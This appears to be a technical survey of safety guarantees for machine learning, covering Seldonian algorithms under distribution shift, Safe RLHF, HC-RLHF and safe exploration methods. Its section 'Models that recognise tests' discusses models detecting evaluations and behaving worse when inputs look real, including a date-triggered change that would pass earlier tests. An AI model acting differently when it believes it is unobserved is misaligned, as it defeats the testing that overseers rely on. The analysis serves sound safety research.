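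Shifty makes two assumptions in place of the i.i.d. one. The first is that the user's shares or ranges are correct, so *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) lists it among methods that require knowledge of the new distribution. If the second group in the example grows to 40% instead of 30%, the failure rate is 4.3%, which is outside the range the algorithm accounted for. The second assumption is that nothing changes *within* each group. If the second group's failure rate rises from 10% to 15%, perhaps because its members begin to use the model for other purposes, the overall rate is 4.85% even if the shares were right.

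Giguere's doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Practical Machine Learning* (2021), also covers changes that are harder to describe than a shift in group shares. The method for these changes relies on a measure of how far the new distribution diverges from the old one. Its guarantees held in experiments where those of standard Seldonian algorithms did not, though the method was less accurate and needed more data. A user who cannot predict which groups will grow may find it just as hard to predict how far the whole distribution will move.

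### When the environment keeps changing

Chandak and colleagues studied decisions in an environment that changes gradually, such as the treatment of a patient whose sensitivity to insulin varies over time. The existing policy may also get worse in such an environment, so the fallback is not automatically safe. Their algorithm, SPIN, compares forecasts for the old and new policies:

1. It uses importance sampling to estimate how well each policy would have done in every past episode.
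2. It fits a curve to these estimates and extends it into the future.
3. It creates many alternative histories by randomly flipping the signs of the differences between the estimates and the curve, and refits the curve to each one. The spread of the resulting forecasts gives a confidence interval. (Statisticians call this procedure the wild bootstrap.)
4. It adopts the new policy only if the lower bound on its future performance is above the upper bound for the old one.

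The researchers tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system for a customer whose interests vary with the seasons. They compared it with a safety test that assumes a constant environment, and with a version of SPIN without a safety test. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method violated the safety constraint, averaged over 1,000 settings of the algorithm. The target was 5%.

| Speed of change | SPIN | Test assuming no change | Forecasts without a safety test |
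|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| Slow | 4.7% | 19.8% | 37.6% |
| Medium | 6.4% | 15.3% | 40.2% |
| Fast | 6.6% | 11.9% | 38.6% |

The test that assumed no change did worst when the environment changed slowly. Slow changes were hard to notice, while fast changes made the data so noisy that the test rarely approved a new policy. A small departure from the i.i.d. assumption can therefore still be unsafe. SPIN came much closer to the target but exceeded it at the higher speeds. Its confidence intervals are exact only in the limit of infinitely many episodes.

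SPIN assumes that each policy's performance follows a smooth curve. Chandak and colleagues first considered a more basic assumption, that the environment changes only slightly between episodes, but they proved that this allows large swings in performance. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the algorithm discounts future rewards by 1% per step, so that total performance lies between −100 and 100. If the probabilities of what happens next change by a total of 0.001 per episode, their bound allows performance to move by 9.9 points per episode, enough to cross the whole range in about 20 episodes.

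SPIN assumes that change follows smooth curves, which excludes sudden breaks such as damage to a robot or a completely new task. It also assumes that the system's actions do not influence how the environment changes. That is plausible for the seasons but less so for people, who respond to the systems they deal with. *Fairness Transferability* gives the example of loan applicants who change their details, or stop applying, in response to a lender's policy. Chatbot users can be more hostile, since those who search for prompts that defeat the safeguards shift the distribution of prompts towards the model's weaknesses. The first Seldonian application to language models, by Chittepu and colleagues, assumes that this distribution is fixed.

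### Models that recognise tests

Some AI models can tell whether they are in a test or in real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins et al., 2025) tested this by showing leading models a mixture of test and real-world transcripts and asking them which were which. The best models did much better than chance, though not as well as people. The study did not measure whether models behave worse when they believe the situation is real.

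A Seldonian guarantee can hold even if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test, as long as the test inputs are a random sample from the same distribution as the inputs in deployment. Any feature that makes the model suspect a test will then be just as common in deployment, so the model's average behaviour will be the same in testing and deployment. The guarantee breaks when test inputs differ detectably from deployment inputs and the model behaves worse on the inputs that look real.

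We can calculate how detectable the difference has to be. Let p be the rate of harmful behaviour in tests and q the higher rate in deployment. Given an equal mixture of cases, an observer could guess "deployment" whenever the model does harm and "test" whenever it doesn't. This guess is right with probability

1/2 + (q − p)/2.

The model's behaviour depends only on its input and on chance, so the gap between p and q is limited by how well a detector can tell test inputs from real ones. If the best possible detector is right 55% of the time, q can exceed p by at most 10 percentage points. If it is right 50.5% of the time, the limit is one percentage point. A user who wants to keep harmful behaviour below 1% therefore needs test inputs that are almost impossible to distinguish from real ones.

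Reweighting the data, as Shifty does, may not help if the model misbehaves only on inputs that never occur in the test, because the test data then contains no examples of the misbehavior to weight more heavily.

A better remedy is to test the model on a random sample of real requests, with the same instructions and tools it will have in use. This works best when the model gives a single answer to each request. An agent that takes many steps also needs replies from websites, programs or people, and if a tester simulates these replies, the model may detect that it is being tested. Past requests also contain signs of their date, and a model that behaves differently after a certain date could pass any test run before then.

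## Language models, constrained reinforcement learning and safe exploration

Constrained reinforcement learning is an older way of limiting harm than the Seldonian framework, and the first Seldonian algorithm for language models builds on it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its policy to earn more. The constrained version adds a second number, the cost, which measures harm, and a limit d:

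maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d.

Chua and colleagues describe a version for language models in which the situation is the text so far, the action is the next piece of text, and the cost might be a toxicity score.

### Choosing the penalty weight

Algorithms usually turn the limit into a penalty and maximise

reward − λ × (cost − d),

where the weight λ is zero or more. If λ is too small, the system ignores the limit. If it is too large, the system avoids harm by doing nothing useful.

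The supplement to the 2019 Seldonian paper shows how hard it is to find the right weight, λ, by hand. In Thomas and colleagues' invented hiring example, ordinary regression leaves a gap of 2/3 between two groups' average errors. Bringing the average gap below 0.1 took a λ of about 4.9. They found this value by training on 1,000 fresh data sets and plotting the gap against λ, which they could do only because they had invented the population, whereas an employer has just one data set. The right weight also varies between problems. In the Brazilian student data, a weight of 1.0 was enough to bring the gap down to 0.04. A limit on the gap is easier to choose because it is in units the user understands, such as grade points.

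Many algorithms now adjust λ during training, raising it when the measured cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. The user no longer has to search for λ, but the measured cost is still an estimate from limited data. The user also has no finite-sample guarantee, meaning a bound on the probability that the returned model breaks the limit, given the amount of data used.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) also object, in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, that adjusting λ satisfies the constraint only on average over training. If the cost swings between 0.5 below the limit and 0.5 above it, the average meets the limit but the final model may not. They instead use a fixed λ, with a penalty that applies only above the limit. If rewards lie between 0 and 10, their theorem shows that a λ of 100 keeps the cost at most 0.1 above the limit. However, the theorem describes a perfectly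 optimised model, and in practice they train with a moderate λ. Although the title uses the word "certifiable", the theorem is not a statistical guarantee for a model trained on finite data.

### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to score well with a reward model trained to predict which responses annotators prefer. A single overall preference combines judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, which conflict when a user asks for help with a crime.

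In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. Annotators also labelled each response as safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm. The cost model learned from these labels to score harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below.

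The researchers first required every response to have a cost of zero or less. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce this, they limited the average cost instead, but a low average can hide rare, severe harm. They then trained Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, in three rounds with an adjustable λ. On their evaluation prompts, the share of responses that annotators considered harmful fell from 53% to 2.5%. In a separate comparison, none of seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable λ.

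This is a large improvement, as measured by people rather than by the cost model. But the researchers could not have known in advance how likely training was to produce a model within the limit.

### Adding a safety test

High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF), the method that Chittepu and colleagues proposed in June 2025, adds a Seldonian guarantee to Safe RLHF. During training it uses a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

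average cost + K × standard deviation of the costs ≤ τ.

τ is the user's limit on average cost. K depends on δ, on the number of responses in each training batch, and on the number of held-out prompts. After training, the language model answers the held-out prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and a t-test gives an upper bound on the average cost. If the bound is above τ, the algorithm returns No Solution Found (NSF).

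The margin in training can be far larger than the margin in the test. Suppose δ is 0.1, each batch has 64 responses, and there are 4,000 held-out prompts. With the researchers' recommended settings, K is about 0.69, while the safety test adds only 0.02 standard deviations. A model that meets the training constraint will then pass the test easily unless it behaves quite differently on new prompts.

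Chittepu and colleagues tested the method on three open-weight models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. To check the guarantee, they ran 30 trials with the smallest model, setting δ to 0.1 and τ to 0. They used training sets of 1,000 prompts resampled from their data. All 30 candidates passed the safety test, and none was unsafe on a large held-out data set.

They also trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model under five limits, with 72,000 training examples and 4,000 for the safety test. They ran one trial per limit.

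| Limit on average cost (τ) | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| HC-RLHF | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |

Finally, they used GPT-4 to compare responses to 100 new prompts from Llama models trained by the two methods. GPT-4 rated the HC-RLHF response more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30. It rated the HC-RLHF response more harmless in 46 cases and less harmless in 29. On a separate set of prompts covering eight kinds of harm, HC-RLHF won 28% of comparisons, lost 17% and tied the rest.

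### How much the trials show

Thirty independent trials without a failure would show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 9.5%, barely under the permitted 10%. These trials were not fully independent, because the training sets all came from the same pool of data.

A more serious gap is that the algorithm never rejected a candidate. It would have returned the same 30 models without the safety test, so the experiment supports the pessimistic training but not the test. A better experiment would run the test on many models that narrowly exceed the limit and count how many pass.

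The results at −9 and −12 are what one would expect if training with a margin helps, but a single run cannot establish a failure rate, as Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge. The GPT-4 results have the separate advantage that GPT-4 was not used in training. If the two models were equally helpful, a split at least as uneven as 55 to 30 would occur by chance about 1% of the time. The corresponding probability for the harmlessness result is about 6%, so the evidence is weaker for harmlessness, which matters more here. Both comparisons also use only one trained model from each method.

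The proof assumes that the average cost follows a normal distribution, so by the 2019 paper's standard HC-RLHF is quasi-Seldonian. This is probably the easiest weakness to fix. Chittepu and colleagues describe a version that uses Hoeffding's inequality instead. If the costs lie between −20 and 20, 4,000 prompts and a δ of 0.1 give a margin of about 0.7, which is small compared with the differences between the limits they tried. Changing the inequality would not remove the other assumption, that users' prompts stay the same after training.

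### Errors in the cost model

HC-RLHF uses the same cost model to guide training and to test the result. Held-out prompts can reveal overfitting to the training prompts, but not errors in the cost model, because those errors will be the same on new prompts. If the cost model assigns a low cost to dangerous advice in a polite tone, training will favour such advice and it will pass the safety test.

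Learned cost models make many errors. The models Dai and colleagues trained correctly identified the more harmful of two responses in 70% to 76% of test pairs, and classified 85% to 96% of individual responses correctly as safe or unsafe. The human data is part of the problem, since annotators agreed with each other on safety only about 67% of the time.

Pandit and colleagues found that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts to keywords. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock and is told that this isn't realistic without a lockpick and that the character should call a locksmith. The cost model rated this harmless answer as unsafe. These false alarms make a language model less helpful. The opposite error, a low score for a harmful response that avoids the keywords, is more dangerous because it can lead to a false certificate.

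They also blame the use of comparisons. When annotators compare two harmless responses, the cost model must still learn to score one as more harmful. Six responses to a prompt produce 15 comparisons but only six safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels and push a safe response's cost above zero. Pandit and colleagues instead trained a classifier on the safety labels alone, and report that it agrees with human judgements about 92% of the time. The best way to build a cost model is still unsettled, because Dai and colleagues had tried using a safety classifier's scores as the cost and found that this reduced harm much less than their own cost model did.

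HC-RLHF goes the other way and drops the safety labels, which creates a problem for the guarantee. Its cost model learns only from comparisons, using the formula

Pr(response 1 is more harmful) = σ(C₁ − C₂),

where C₁ and C₂ are the two costs and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Adding 5 to every cost leaves all the differences unchanged, so the comparisons do not determine where zero lies. An average cost below zero, or below −12, therefore does not correspond to any particular amount of harm. The safety labels in Safe RLHF at least tie zero to the annotators' idea of the boundary between safe and unsafe.

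One remedy is to keep the cost model for training but have people judge the responses in the safety test. The constraint function g would then be the share of responses they consider harmful, minus a tolerance. With δ = 0.1, about 230 responses with none judged harmful would be enough to certify a rate below 1%. Errors in the cost model would then tend to cause rejections rather than false certificates, although the judges could also make mistakes.

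### Later methods and larger models

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, addresses rare harms with a method called RAD. RAD compares the whole distribution of a model's harm scores with that of a reference model. It sorts each model's scores from lowest to highest and measures the gap at each point. Users can give more weight to the worst cases, as a medical service might want to. In the paper's experiments, RAD produced less harmful responses than Safe RLHF, including on an unfamiliar set of prompts, and remained about as helpful.

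RAD's constraint is weaker than it may seem, because it adds up the improvements and leaves out the deteriorations. If costs fall by 1 for 99% of the distribution and rise by 50 for the worst 1%, the unweighted measure shows an improvement of 0.99. Putting most of the weight on the worst cases reduces this problem. RAD also does not replace the high-confidence guarantee, because it changes the training objective rather than adding a test of the finished model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) moves the trade-off between reward and cost out of training by adjusting how the model selects words, without changing its weights.

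The models in the HC-RLHF experiments are tiny by current standards, but the safety test does not get statistically harder as models grow. Its margin depends on the spread of the costs and the number of prompts, not on the number of parameters. Generating 4,000 responses also takes little compute compared with training a large model.

Other obstacles grow as models become larger and more capable. If the algorithm returns No Solution Found (NSF), a developer may have to pay for another training run and find fresh test data. Repeating the procedure 30 times to check the failure rate is feasible for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but hardly for the largest models. Annotators will also find it harder to recognise harmful answers in technical subjects as models become more capable, which makes the cost model less reliable.

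Safe RLHF and HC-RLHF treat each response as a single action, but an agent may take hundreds of steps with effects outside the conversation. A tester could treat each complete task as one sample and score its outcome, so 4,000 samples would require 4,000 completed tasks. If the agent works with real accounts or real people, it could do harm during the test.

### Safe exploration

Research on safe exploration deals with harm that a system causes while trying actions to gather data. Amodei, Olah and colleagues included it among their five problems in 2016. The Seldonian algorithms described so far mostly avoid this problem by starting from data already collected. In the diabetes experiment, for example, the guarantee limited the risk of switching to a worse policy, but not the harm from the random insulin settings used to collect the data.

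Many methods for safe exploration rely on knowledge of how the system behaves. An engineer might specify that a drone must never come within a metre of a wall, and use a model of its flight to block any action that could take it there. Other methods learn such a model as they go, and assume that similar actions have similar effects. Thomas and colleagues regard some of these methods as special cases of Seldonian or quasi-Seldonian algorithms, because they keep the system out of dangerous states with high probability. But the methods need some prior knowledge of the system's dynamics, and the user must be able to say which states are dangerous. These requirements are realistic for a drone, but much less so for a chatbot, whose effects depend on how people react.

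A Seldonian algorithm for continuous learning would have to limit the total risk over all its updates, however many there are. Thomas and colleagues suggest, as future work, building one from confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold at every point in time simultaneously.

### Conformal Policy Control

Prinster and colleagues proposed a method in March 2026 that explores without a model of the dynamics. Conformal Policy Control starts from a policy that is already known to be safe enough, and limits how far a new, optimised policy can depart from it. For each action, the method takes the smaller of two numbers:

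- the new policy's probability of taking the action
- β times the safe policy's probability of taking it.

It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the safe policy takes three actions with probabilities of 60%, 39% and 1%, and the new policy takes them with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%. With β at 2, the combined policy takes them about 38%, 58% and 4% of the time. The third action, about which there is little past data, is more common than under the safe policy but much less common than under the new one.

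To choose β, the algorithm starts with a very small value, which reproduces the safe policy, and increases it in steps. At each step it reweights past data to estimate the average loss (the measure of harm) under the combined policy, then adds an allowance for the worst possible next outcome. It stops when the total exceeds the user's limit α and keeps the last β that met the limit. This rule prevents it from choosing a larger β that happens to meet the limit after a smaller one has failed. The new policy needs no retraining, and the user can change α later.

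The method requires a safe starting policy, a stable mix of situations and computable probabilities for each action. The guarantee includes a correction for the relative change in β if one data point were replaced. If losses lie between 0 and 1, α is 0.1 and this change averages 2%, the bound on the average loss is 0.118 rather than 0.1. The exact weights require too much computation, so the experiments used approximations, which the theorem does not cover.

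Even with exact weights, this guarantee differs from a Seldonian one because it averages over possible data sets, and neither is stronger in every respect. Ignoring the small correction, suppose that 90% of data sets lead to a policy with a harm rate of 5%, and the other 10% to one with a harm rate of 55%. The average is 10%, so the method meets an α of 0.1. This would violate a Seldonian guarantee with a limit of 10% and a δ of 0.05, because the harm rate exceeds the limit for 10% of data sets. But the Seldonian guarantee would allow a harm rate of 100% for 5% of data sets and 10% for the rest, which gives an average of 14.5%, above α.

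A user can turn a guarantee about the average harm rate into a high-probability guarantee by choosing a much stricter α. If the average harm rate is at most 0.5%, the chance of getting a policy with a harm rate of 10% or more is at most 0.5/10, or 5%. However, the stricter α means the system can explore much less.

One of the experiments illustrates how requiring high confidence can mean losing true claims. Prinster and colleagues used a related method to remove doubtful claims from a language model's answers to medical questions, while limiting the share of false claims among those that remained. Their method kept this share at or below the target on average, and it retained at least as many true claims as a high-probability method called Learn Then Test, often many more. Someone filtering thousands of answers may reasonably prefer control on average. It is less reassuring for a developer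 making a single decision to release a model, because the average is over all the data sets the developer might have had.

Two other experiments tested exploration. In one, the algorithm chose which data to learn from on three regression problems, and kept violations at the 20% target while its predictions improved. In the other, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences for an artificial problem modelled on the design of biological molecules. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules of the problem. Moderate control, with α above 0.6, slightly improved the best results, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts, but most proposals could still be invalid. That is acceptable here because an invalid proposal only wastes one computer evaluation, but it would not be if each one injured someone.
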